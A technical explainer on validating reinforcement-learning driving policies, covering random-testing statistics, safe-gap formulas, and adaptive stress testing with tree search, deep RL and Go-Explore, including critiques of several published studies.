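# Failure search and safety validation for reinforcement-learning driving policies with discrete actions

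## Driving policies with discrete actions and what it means to test them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Applied to cars, it produces a driving policy, a program that decides what the car does next in traffic. About once a second, many such policies pick one manoeuvre from a short list ("change lane left", "slow down"), and ordinary control software operates the steering and brakes to carry it out.

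Safety validation means finding out whether such a policy is safe enough to use. Failure search is the part in which software looks for traffic situations that make the policy crash. Both happen mostly in simulation, where crashes do no damage. A neural network has no written rules to inspect, so testers run the policy repeatedly and observe its behavior. Much of the debate is about whether to draw test situations at random or use a search procedure that picks them where earlier runs suggest failures are likely. Testers call the policy the system under test, the car it drives the ego vehicle, and every other car a background vehicle.

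### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real traffic fits this loosely, because two background drivers at the same position and speed look identical to the policy even if one of them is about to change lanes.

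A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

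In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards.

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one Q-value per action, and the policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value. Training stores past steps in a memory and draws batches from it. For each step, it computes a target from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's current estimate. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the network so that they do not shift with every adjustment. During training, the policy sometimes acts at random to explore. Testers normally switch this off, so the same state always produces the same action, which makes crashes easy to replay. Q-values are estimates learned from the situations the car encountered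 in training, so if a lead car rarely braked hard, the network has had little data to correct its estimates for that situation.

### The highway-env simulator

Several of the policies that follow drive in highway-env, a small open-source simulator by Edouard Leurent that moves rectangular cars along simple roads. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement-learning software, documents the main scenario in *Highway*. By default, the road has four lanes and 50 background vehicles, and an episode lasts 40 seconds. The physics runs at 15 steps a second and the policy makes one decision a second, so an episode contains 40 decisions. At 30 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 30 metres between decisions.

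The policy receives a matrix with one row per car. The Farama Foundation lists five default columns: a flag for whether the row holds a car, the positions x (along the road) and y (across it), and the speeds in both directions. The ego vehicle always takes the top row. In the documentation's worked example, the ego vehicle is at x = 5, y = 4, moving at 15 m/s, and another car is at x = −10, y = 4, moving at 12 m/s, so the other car is in the same lane, 15 metres back and falling behind. The Farama Foundation's source code sets the default at five rows, so the matrix covers at most four other cars out of 50, and the option to include cars behind is off by default. A fast car approaching from the rear can therefore be missing from the matrix when the policy selects a lane change in front of it.

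The Farama Foundation's *Actions* lists five meta-actions, or discrete high-level manoeuvres: LANE_LEFT, IDLE, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER and SLOWER. These change a target lane or a target speed, and lower-level controllers steer and adjust the car's speed towards that target until the next decision. The simulator treats unavailable actions, such as a left lane change from the leftmost lane or FASTER at top speed, as IDLE. A log can therefore record the policy choosing LANE_LEFT for ten seconds while the car drives straight on. The speed targets matter even more for testing, because the only defaults are 20, 25 and 30 m/s, which leaves the ego vehicle with no command for stopping.

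The usual reward pays for speed and charges for collisions. The Farama Foundation writes it as

R(s, a) = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, collision is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, and the coefficients a and b set the trade-off (this a is a weight, not the action). In the highway scenario the speed term runs from 20 to 30 m/s. The Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* shows default weights of 0.4 for speed and −1 for a collision, the Farama Foundation's source code adds up to 0.1 for keeping right, and the simulator rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. Nothing pays for keeping a safe distance as such. A policy has to pick that up from what happens when the car ahead brakes.

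These weights allow more crashes than they seem to. Suppose a car is in the leftmost lane with no time limit, and a crash gives zero reward and ends the episode. After rescaling, the reward per second is about 0.67 at 20 m/s and 0.93 at 30 m/s. With γ = 0.99, driving at 30 m/s has a higher expected return than driving at 20 m/s without crashing, as long as the chance of a crash stays below roughly 0.4% per second, or about 15% over 40 seconds. With γ = 0.8, the limit is around 7% per second. So a policy can crash often even if it has correctly learned to maximize its reward.

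Background vehicles in highway-env follow two rule-based driver models from traffic research. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM; Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. On an open road, the car accelerates towards a desired speed. It eases off and then brakes as the gap shrinks towards a desired gap, which is longer at higher speeds. MOBIL (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2007) governs lane changes. A car changes lanes only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit and the driver's own gain in acceleration, minus a "politeness" share of the neighbours' losses, exceeds a threshold. This traffic is orderly, so random testing in it will seldom show how a policy copes with a reckless driver.

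### Test cases, failures and valid failures

A test case is everything needed to rerun one episode: each car's starting position and speed, and whatever determines how the background vehicles behave afterwards (for example, a driver model with a random seed, or a fixed list of actions). A failure is an event the tester has defined as unacceptable, which in most of the studies means a collision.

Counting collisions alone is a poor test of a policy, because a background vehicle that swerves into the ego vehicle's door from two metres away causes a collision whatever the policy does. A failure is therefore called valid only if a better policy could have avoided it in the same situation. This is awkward to check, but discrete actions help somewhat. With five actions and one decision a second, a tester who can rewind the simulator can replay the last three seconds before a crash in all 125 ways.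 If any replay avoids the crash, the crash was avoidable. If none does, an earlier action may still have prevented it. Before counting valid failures, the tester also has to decide whether the better policy is limited to the same five actions. Behind a stationary queue, a car whose slowest target speed is 20 m/s will hit something whatever it chooses, while a driver with a brake pedal might stop.

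Test methods also differ in how much access to the policy they need. With black-box access, the tester can feed in situations and observe the resulting actions, but cannot see the network's weights or Q-values. Q-values are useful when available because a large gap between the values of the best and worst actions marks a state where the choice of action matters a lot. The search budget is the number of episodes, simulation steps or hours that a method may use. It should include the method's own training, since a learned adversary that makes the ego vehicle crash in its first test episode may have already trained for a hundred thousand episodes.

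What a tester should do depends on the question. One valid, replayable collision is enough to show that the policy can fail, however contrived the events leading to it. Finding out which failures are likely also requires a probability model of traffic, since a crash that needs three drivers to misbehave within the same second matters less than one that needs a single late brake. To estimate how often the policy fails, the tester must sample episodes from the traffic that the claim is about, or correct for sampling them differently, as importance sampling does. A search that finds 500 collisions in 1,000 episodes shows that the policy can fail, but 50% is not an estimate of its crash rate, because the search selected the episodes.

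### How close is too close

A collision is a late and coarse signal, so some testers also want to count moments when the ego vehicle merely follows too closely. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, supplies formulas for this. For two cars in one lane the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

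or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear driver takes to react, and a_max is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time. After reacting, the rear car brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The opening two terms give the ground that the rear car covers before it reacts, the next is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The formula thus assumes bad luck on every count: the front car stands on its brakes while the rear car is still speeding up.

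Suppose a rear car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a front car at 25 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s². During the response, the rear car covers 30 + 1 = 31 metres and reaches 32 m/s. Its braking distance is then 32²/8 = 128 metres, and the front car's is 25²/16, or about 39 metres. The safe gap is therefore 31 + 128 − 39, or about 120 metres.

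At 30 m/s that is four seconds of driving, twice the gap that the two-second rule recommends. The required gap depends heavily on the parameters. If the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², the gap drops to about 56 metres. Yan and colleagues use a related rule, in which the following car holds its speed during the reaction time and then brakes as hard as it can. For the same speeds, a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s² for both cars, their rule gives about 47 metres. Counts of "unsafe distance" from two studies are therefore comparable only if the formula and the parameters match.

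### What random testing can prove

Random testing runs the policy in situations, or against background actions, sampled without using earlier results. If each episode independently ends in failure with probability p, the tester needs 1/p episodes on average to see a failure. For a policy that crashes with probability 1 in 1,000, that average is 1,000 episodes, but there is a 37% chance that a run of 1,000 will contain no crash.

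If a policy fails with probability p per episode, the probability that n episodes pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives np ≈ 3. So after n episodes without a failure, the tester can put p below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that a policy with a higher failure rate would pass all n episodes less than 5% of the time. A hundred episodes without a failure give a bound of 3%, and 5,000 give 0.06%. The approximation is slightly less accurate when n is very small. For ten episodes it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

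The rule requires independent episodes and a policy that stays the same throughout. The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the episodes, so it no longer applies if the traffic changes.

### How developers test their own policies

Most developers also use random testing to check the policies they publish. One of the larger samples is in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026), where the ego vehicle merges from an on-ramp into a lane of traffic. Its actions are continuous rather than discrete. Every half second, the policy sets an acceleration between −9.81 and 9.81 m/s², and a path tracker steers. In 5,000 random scenarios, the policy trained for fast adaptation had no collisions, and a conventionally pretrained one had six.

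Taken at face value, that puts the clean policy's crash rate below 0.06%, compared with an observed 0.12% for the pretrained policy. The difference would also be unlikely to arise by chance, since if both policies were equally likely to crash, all six collisions would involve the pretrained one only 1 time in 64. But the 5,000 scenarios consist of 50 tasks with 100 starting states each. Each task sets how aggressively the eight other drivers behave, so scenarios within a task resemble each other. If all six crashes came from one task, the result is closer to one bad task in 50 against none in 50, which is weak evidence that the policies differ. Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu report only the totals, so readers can't tell whether the crashes were concentrated in this way.

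The traffic is gentle as well. The background vehicles are players in the same game, and their own rewards include collision avoidance. Every scenario starts with at least 7 metres between the centres of successive cars in a lane, and with each car at least 4 seconds from hitting the one ahead at the current closing speed. These choices are sensible for studying adaptation, but they mean that the 0.06% crash rate applies only to this kind of traffic and not to motorway merging in general.

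The discrete-action highway study by Yan and colleagues shows how much the choice of test traffic can matter. It ran in CARLA, a more detailed open-source driving simulator. The policy starts from the familiar five actions and merges the two lane changes into one, leaving four. Up to 11 DQNs propose actions, and a table based on the safe-distance rule filters out the unsafe ones. On a three-lane road in ordinary traffic, the collision rate was 0.00% over 10 runs of 100 episodes each, so by the 3/n rule the true rate is below 0.3%. In traffic where neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane when it came close, the collision rate was 13.4%, about 45 times that bound. Each neighbouring car did this at most once per episode, with a probability of at most 1 in 9.

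Both numbers are correct, but they describe different kinds of traffic, and the clean result alone would not have revealed the other. The 13.4% doesn't measure only the policy's mistakes, since a forced lane change at close range may leave no safe action. The veto table doesn't guarantee safety in these cases either, because when the gaps in front, behind and alongside all break the rule, it marks IDLE as safe by convention. Speeds are also low for highway driving, with the ego vehicle limited to 10 m/s and the surrounding cars starting at 5 to 6 m/s.

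Smaller samples are common. In *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghoreishee, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compare DQNs in highway-env, each of which outputs one Q-value per discrete action. Some use conventional networks and some use spiking ones, which pass on brief pulses to save computation. They trained each version five times from different random seeds and gave every saved policy about ten to twenty test runs. In the highway scenario they found crash frequencies "nearly identical across models". With ten runs, a policy that never crashed could still have a true crash rate of up to 26%, so we would expect nearly identical frequencies even if the policies differed quite a lot. Pooling the five seeds gives 50 runs, but they come from five different policies, so the result describes the training recipe rather than any one network that might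 be put in a car. Their highway reward also sets the collision penalty equal to the high-speed reward, which favors fast driving over avoiding crashes even more than the default weights do.

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), again using highway-env, tests a policy in 100 episodes of 60 seconds at each of three traffic densities. The policy is a small language model that chooses among three discrete actions (left, keep lane, right), while a lower-level planner controls speed and braking under explicit safety constraints. It completed 100% of the episodes in the lightest traffic, 98% at the middle density and 84% in the heaviest. Zero failures in 100 episodes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, and two failures with a rate between about 0.2% and 7%. One of the baselines, a policy with an attention network trained with another standard algorithm (PPO), completed 94%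 of the episodes in light traffic, apparently by following the car ahead and almost never changing lanes.

The DQN baseline in the same comparison did far worse, with success rates of 67%, 24% and 7%. This may be the most useful result for failure search, because it shows how quickly random sampling can find a crash. A tester who draws episodes at random needs about three on average to crash that DQN in light traffic, and in dense traffic the first episode is usually enough. A search method that takes ten episodes to find its first collision there has done worse than random sampling.

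## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely collision

When a policy rarely crashes, random testing reveals little about how it fails. Adaptive stress testing (AST) treats the search for a failure as a decision problem. A search program, called the solver, controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as sensor errors or pedestrian movements. The solver receives more reward if it reaches a failure, and more still if that failure is a likely one.

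The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of converging aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely failure because extreme enough disturbances can almost always cause some failure.

### What the solver maximizes

At each time step t, the solver picks a disturbance x_t, meaning a value for every random quantity in that step. A probability model of the environment gives the likelihood p(x_t | s_t) of that disturbance in the current state s_t. If the disturbances at different steps are independent given the state, the likelihood of a whole path is the product

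p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

AST searches for the path to failure whose step likelihoods have the largest product. Reinforcement learning maximizes sums, so the reward for each step is the logarithm of its likelihood. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger product has a larger logarithm, so the failure path with the highest sum is the most likely one. Suppose two paths each reach a crash in two steps, the first with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 and the second with 0.2 and 0.2. The products are 0.05 and 0.04, and the sums of the natural logarithms are −3.0 and −3.2, so the first path, with one routine step and one rare step, ranks higher by both measures.

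In the driving versions of AST, the reward has three cases:

- zero when the run reaches a failure
- a large penalty when the run ends without one, often larger the further the car was from a collision
- at every other step, a cost that grows as the chosen disturbance becomes less likely

The penalty has to outweigh any realistic sum of step costs. Otherwise the solver would do best by producing an ordinary, uneventful run.

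Independence between time steps is a strong assumption in traffic. A driver looking at a phone one second is probably still looking at it the next. Unless the state records this distraction, the model greatly underestimates the probability of a three-second lapse, and the search will favor other failures over those the lapse causes.

The simulator needs only three functions to work with a solver. "Initialise" resets it to the starting state. "Step" takes a disturbance, moves the simulation forward, and returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. A termination check returns whether the run has reached a failure or its time limit. Because the solver controls all the randomness, the same disturbances always reproduce the same run. The solver can use the list of past disturbances to represent the simulator's hidden state, so the tester doesn't need to look inside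 the system under test. This mattered for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues received as compiled software that did not expose its internal state.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) as their solver. It builds a tree of partial runs, with the starting state at the root and a branch for each choice tried so far. Their solver doesn't set the disturbances directly. It chooses a seed, a number that fixes the output of the simulator's random-number generator, and the simulator then draws the disturbance from the probability model. Each pass goes as follows:

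1. Start at the root and follow branches down the tree. At each node, take the seed with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n), where Q is the average return from that seed, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and c is a constant.
2. If the node has fewer than k·N^α seeds, try a new random seed there instead. With the aircraft study's settings (k = 0.5, α = 0.85), a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
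3. On reaching a state outside the tree, add it as a node and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards, update Q along the path, and store the run if it is the best so far.

The square root in the formula is a bonus for seeds that the search has rarely tried. Suppose one seed has an average return of −60 after 20 tries and another has −75 after two. With c = 100, as in the aircraft study, they score about −21 and +49, so the search tries the apparently worse seed again. As n grows, the bonus shrinks and the search relies more on the average return. Disturbances generated from random seeds occur with the frequencies in the model, so the random part of each pass is ordinary random testing. MCTS adds to this by repeatedly returning to promising beginnings.

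The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 passes per encounter with at most 50 steps each. A near-collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. With three aircraft and 1,000 passes, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Lee and colleagues also compared MCTS with plain random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time, and random sampling found no near-collisions. This is good evidence for guided search, at least for a system that rarely fails. As with any guided search, the 18% is not a failure rate, and the search may have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

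Some failures pointed to a design fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some three-aircraft encounters every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures required rare pilot behaviour, such as manoeuvring hard against an instruction before obeying it. The model assigned one two-aircraft path a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Such a density is useful for ranking paths, but it isn't the probability of a collision and can't be used alone to estimate how often collisions happen.

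Lee and colleagues also searched for paths on which one system fails and another succeeds. Across 2,700 encounters, they found 28 near-collisions that ACAS X had and its predecessor TCAS avoided, and 39 that TCAS had and ACAS X avoided. Each search could return ten paths, so it is safer to compare the number of distinct starting encounters, which was 10 for the first group and 22 for the second. A developer who has retrained a driving policy could use the same set-up to check whether the new version crashes where the old one didn't.

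### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2019) applied the method to driving. The ego vehicle is rule-based, with no learned policy, and approaches a crossing at 25 mph (11.17 m/s) with no other traffic. It follows a modified Intelligent Driver Model, braking for the nearest pedestrian in the road as it would for a car ahead, but does not respond to pedestrians who have not yet stepped off the kerb. The solver's action at each step consists of six continuous values per pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

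Koren and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance M instead of the log-likelihood to measure how unusual an action is. For a single number, M is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. If pedestrians' accelerations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², an acceleration of 3 m/s² has M = 3. For several independent numbers, M is the square root of the sum of their squared distances. In a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is a constant minus M²/2, so an acceleration of 3 m/s² is about 90 times less likely than zero acceleration.

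The step reward in the crossing experiment is −log(1 + M), and later AST papers use −M. Neither ranks paths exactly by likelihood. Compare a pedestrian who accelerates at 1 m/s² for three steps with one who accelerates at 3 m/s² for one step and holds course for two. The gentle path is about 20 times more likely, but −M gives both paths a total penalty of 3. With −log(1 + M), the penalty is 2.08 for the gentle path and 1.39 for the violent one, so the reward favors the less likely path. A penalty of M²/2 would have avoided this. The crossing experiment's deep-RL solver also discounts rewards by 0.99 per step, so an unlikely action at the end of a 100-step run is penalized about a third as much as the same action at the start. In the driving papers, "most likely failure" therefore means the failure found with the lowest total penalty, which only approximates likelihood.

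The probability model is also simple, in that pedestrians on average hold their course regardless of what the car does. Real pedestrians look at approaching cars, and Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to later work.

They compared MCTS with a deep-RL solver, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network takes in the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs a mean for each disturbance, and the solver samples around those means. After each batch of runs, training shifts the network towards the disturbances that earned more reward than expected. The network can adjust each disturbance gradually, whereas MCTS can only choose among the random draws it has made. Unlike MCTS, however, the network needs access to the simulator's state.

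Both solvers found collisions in all three scenarios. Reward closer to zero means a likelier collision by the approximate cost.

| Scenario | MCTS reward | MCTS reward with sensor errors set to zero | Deep-RL reward | Simulator steps, MCTS | Simulator steps, deep RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | −131 | −71 | −62 | 491 million | 0.8 million |
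| One pedestrian, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | −38 | −15 | −1.7 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 | 1,610 million | 1 million |

Deep RL found a more likely collision than MCTS every time. With one pedestrian starting at 2 metres, much of its lead comes from sensor noise, because MCTS draws small random errors at every step and together they make its collision less likely. With two pedestrians, the lead remains large even without the noise. A single seed controls both pedestrians, so MCTS can't keep one on a steady course while it tries different movements for the other.

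The step counts are less convincing. Koren and colleagues took the average number of steps that MCTS needed to find a first collision and multiplied it by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single MCTS run took about 4.9 million steps with the 2-metre start, 18,500 with the 4-metre start and 16 million with two pedestrians. Compared with a single MCTS run, deep RL needed about a sixth as many steps with the 2-metre start and a sixteenth as many with two pedestrians, but about 40 times as many with the 4-metre start. Even with the multiplication, the claim that deep RL needs less than 1% of the steps is false for the 4-metre start, where the published numbers give 43%.

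The experiment has no random baseline. One would have helped with the 4-metre start, where a pedestrian who simply keeps walking gets hit, so random testing would probably have found the collision quickly. This is also the only one of the three collisions that Koren and colleagues blame on the car, and they suggest fixing it by having the car watch for people beyond the kerb. They blame the pedestrian in the other two, so the car's designer can learn very little from those collisions.

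The deep-RL solver could handle only one starting situation at a time. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, replaced its network with a recurrent one, which carries a memory from step to step. The new network takes the previous disturbance and the starting conditions as inputs, so the solver no longer needs the simulator's state. They trained a single network on random starts, with the car roughly 26 to 44 metres away and moving at about 8 to 14 m/s.

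### Unavoidable and repeated collisions

The collisions that the pedestrian causes result from the reward, which treats every collision as a success and gives no bonus for a new kind. The solver therefore finds one easy way to cause a crash and refines it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran MCTS on a crossing with two rule-based cars and two pedestrians. The search returned 25 failures, all of the same type, in which the lead car stops well before the crossing and a pedestrian walks up to it.

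To deal with unavoidable collisions, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules behind the safe-gap formula, to decide when the car had behaved improperly. Their RSS reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a set share of the time steps. They trained a deep-RL solver with the original reward and another with the RSS reward, both on a crossing with one pedestrian, and sampled 1,000 action sequences from each. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most of the collisions. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for over a quarter of the run. The published formula appears to contain a misprint, because among runs without a counted failure, the penalty grows as the car behaves worse, which contradicts the text.

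Breaking the RSS rules does not by itself make a collision a valid failure, meaning one that a better policy could have avoided. In Corso and colleagues' example, the car never stops for the pedestrian because the solver has corrupted its sensor readings. The car is to blame under RSS, but another policy with the same false readings might also have hit the pedestrian. A tester who wants to examine only the policy's decisions could take sensor errors out of the solver's control.

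To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for new kinds of failure. The method cuts each trajectory into a fixed number of segments, averages the positions in each, and measures how far these averages lie from those of failures already found. With the same number of MCTS iterations as before, the 25 failures now included 4 in which the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the lead car. The pedestrian still caused the other 15. The failures were clearly more varied, but Corso and colleagues did not test the novelty bonus together with the RSS reward, which is the combination a tester would want.

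### When likely actions lead away from a crash

The step cost can also stop the solver from finding any failure. This can happen when the penalty for a run without a collision doesn't depend on how close the pedestrian came to the car. Until the solver happens to cause a collision, its runs are then scored differently only because of their step costs. It learns to choose ordinary actions, which a well-designed car handles without crashing. The crossing experiment avoided this problem by including a distance term that made the penalty smaller for near misses.

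In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) removed the distance term to test which solvers could still find failures. They added Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete several tasks before earning any reward. Go-Explore keeps a pool of intermediate points from earlier runs. It picks one, favoring rarely visited points and those with high estimated value, replays the actions that led there, and takes random actions from there. In the AST version, a point is a time step combined with a rounded action, so the solver doesn't need the simulator's state.

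The ego vehicle is the same rule-based car, and the pedestrian starts either 4 or 6 metres from the centre of the car's lane. From 6 metres, average behaviour no longer leads to a collision. Each solver ran for 100 iterations with the same batch size.

| Pedestrian's start | Distance term | Steps in 5 seconds | Solvers that found a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m | yes | 50 | deep RL, MCTS, Go-Explore |
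| 6 m | no | 50 | MCTS, Go-Explore |
| 6 m | no | 100 | Go-Explore |

The choice of solver depends on how much guidance the reward gives. Deep RL found the most likely collisions when the reward included the distance term, but found none without it. MCTS found more likely collisions than Go-Explore when the five seconds were divided into 50 steps, but failed when they were divided into 100. A policy that decides once a second over a 40-second highway episode makes 40 decisions, which is closer to the 50-step case, although each decision may involve many more cars. A simulator can usually supply the distance, so leaving it out of the reward often makes the search needlessly difficult.

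The 4-metre start also tests whether AST finds the most likely failure. The pedestrian's average behavior leads to a collision there, so the best possible reward is exactly zero. None of the three solvers got close. Koren and Kochenderfer then refined each result with the backwards algorithm, which trains a network from the last step of a known collision, then from one step earlier, and so on back to the start. This brought the MCTS and deep-RL results very near zero and also improved the collisions from the 6-metre starts. The refinement used batches ten times as large, so part of the gain may come from the extra simulation.

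### Several lanes and discrete manoeuvres

All these driving tests use one road layout, rule-based ego cars and continuous disturbances. *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-lane road with 40 vehicles and a speed limit of 25 m/s. The solver gives the surrounding cars one of five manoeuvres: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, decelerate or hold speed. The ego vehicle is still rule-based, combining MOBIL's lane-change rules with a car-following model that also takes account of the car behind. The study therefore applies discrete actions to the traffic and doesn't test a learned driving policy.

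Its reward has no term for the likelihood of an action. Such a term would be hard to define with a Mahalanobis distance, since "change lane left" has no mean or standard deviation. Trinh and colleagues instead use time to collision, the time until two cars would hit each other if both kept going as they are. If this is below a threshold, they set the "collision probability" to 1, and otherwise to the threshold divided by the time to collision. With a threshold of 3 seconds, two cars that are 6 seconds from colliding get a value of 0.5, which is a score rather than a measured probability. The reward weights the ego vehicle's collision score at 0.8 and keeping the other cars safe from one another at 0.2. Trinh and colleagues chose these weights because the resulting mix of rear-end, lane-change and other crashes came closest to California's reports on autonomous vehicles. A realistic mix of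 crash types doesn't make any individual crash likely, so the method no longer searches for the most likely failure in the original sense.

The new reward produced 1,087 crashes, against 665 for the method from the crossing experiment. In about a fifth of those 1,087, surrounding cars also hit each other. Scoring only the ego vehicle's collisions gave 888 crashes, and scoring only the other cars' safety gave 766, so combining the two helps. Trinh and colleagues describe the solver as deep Q-learning in one place and PPO in another, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

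The study did not compare the new method with random manoeuvres. If the stated 40,000 time steps cover the whole run, the new method caused a crash about every 37 steps, and at that rate random manoeuvres might also have caused many crashes. In 742 of the 1,087 crashes (68%), the other car was behind the ego vehicle just before impact. The ego vehicle may have caused some of these by braking or changing lanes badly, but many could be the following driver's fault, and the study did not test whether the ego vehicle could have avoided them.

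## A highway policy tested with human judgements of danger

The AST driving experiments described so far all tested rule-based cars. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) applied the method to a learned policy in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. The policy is a DQN that drives in highway-env and chooses among the usual five meta-actions. The solver controls the eight cars nearest the ego vehicle with the same five commands. Du and Driggs-Campbell had presented the study at a robotics conference in 2021, three years before Trinh and colleagues tried discrete manoeuvres against a rule-based car.

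AST normally looks for the most likely failure. Du and Driggs-Campbell dropped that goal because they saw no workable way to calculate how likely a set of eight manoeuvres is. Instead, they looked for crashes preceded by a lot of dangerous driving, and trained a neural network on human judgements to recognise dangerous moments. They claim that the failures found this way are more informative, but not that the method finds more failures or finds them sooner.

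### Why the likelihood term breaks down

In standard AST, as Koren and colleagues describe it, the simulator returns the probability of every step the solver takes. This probability is simple to calculate for one pedestrian whose acceleration has a known mean and spread. With eight cars and five manoeuvres each, the solver chooses among 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions at every step, and the likelihood term requires a probability for each of them in every traffic state.

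Joint actions are harder to model because drivers react to each other. If each driver chose independently of what the others were doing in that second, eight lists of five probabilities would be enough for a given state, and the probability of a joint action would be the product of eight numbers. For example, if the cars to the left and right of a gap in the middle lane each move into it with probability 0.1, independence implies that both do so at once with probability 0.01. In real traffic, one driver usually sees the other start to move and holds back, so the true probability should be a good deal lower, and a search that relied on the product would overestimate how likely the two cars are to move into the gap together.

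The Mahalanobis distance, which the pedestrian experiments used in place of probability, does not work here either, because manoeuvres have no mean or spread. Numbering the manoeuvres from 1 to 5 would not solve this, because "lane left" would then be closer to "lane right" than to "brake" only because of the order of the list.

Du and Driggs-Campbell conclude that a full probability model may be infeasible for such systems, and that any proxy might have to be built by hand. A rough proxy is not that hard to build in highway-env, though, because the simulator already has a driver model that can compute what each background car would normally do next. The model outputs an acceleration, which the tester would have to round to accelerate, idle or brake. Suppose the tester gives the normal manoeuvre a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four 0.025. A step in which all eight cars drive normally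 then has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and every car that departs from its model makes the step 36 times less likely. If improbable steps were penalised accordingly, the search would rank a crash that needs one reckless driver above a crash that needs four. The 0.9 is arbitrary unless it comes from traffic data, and the proxy still treats the drivers as independent within each second. But it would at least penalise reckless driving, whereas the rewards that Du and Driggs-Campbell used carry no penalty even for eight simultaneous swerves.

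The number of joint actions also limits how much the search can cover. Ten steps allow about 8 × 10⁵⁵ sequences. Some are duplicates, since the simulator treats an unavailable manoeuvre as IDLE, but removing them would hardly help. With the settings from the aircraft study, tree search tries about 25 options at a node after 100 visits, or 0.006% of the joint actions here. The reward therefore has to guide the search using a very small sample of them.

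### Following distance and Q-values

Du and Driggs-Campbell compared three rewards. In all of them the solver receives 0 on reaching a collision and −∞ if time runs out without one. They differ in what the solver earns at every other step:

| Reward | Amount earned at each step before the end |
| --- | --- |
| Following distance | h(s) |
| Q-value criticality | max over a of Q(s, a) − mean over a of Q(s, a) |
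| Human labels | (1 − σ²)·β·μ + σ²·h(s) |

Here h(s) is the distance from the ego vehicle to the nearest car ahead in its lane, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a danger score from the classifier trained on human labels. The constant β scales that score up to a size similar to h(s).

The implementation presumably used a large finite penalty in place of −∞. Tree search averages the returns of all runs through a branch, so with a literal −∞, a single run without a crash would leave the branch's average at −∞ permanently.

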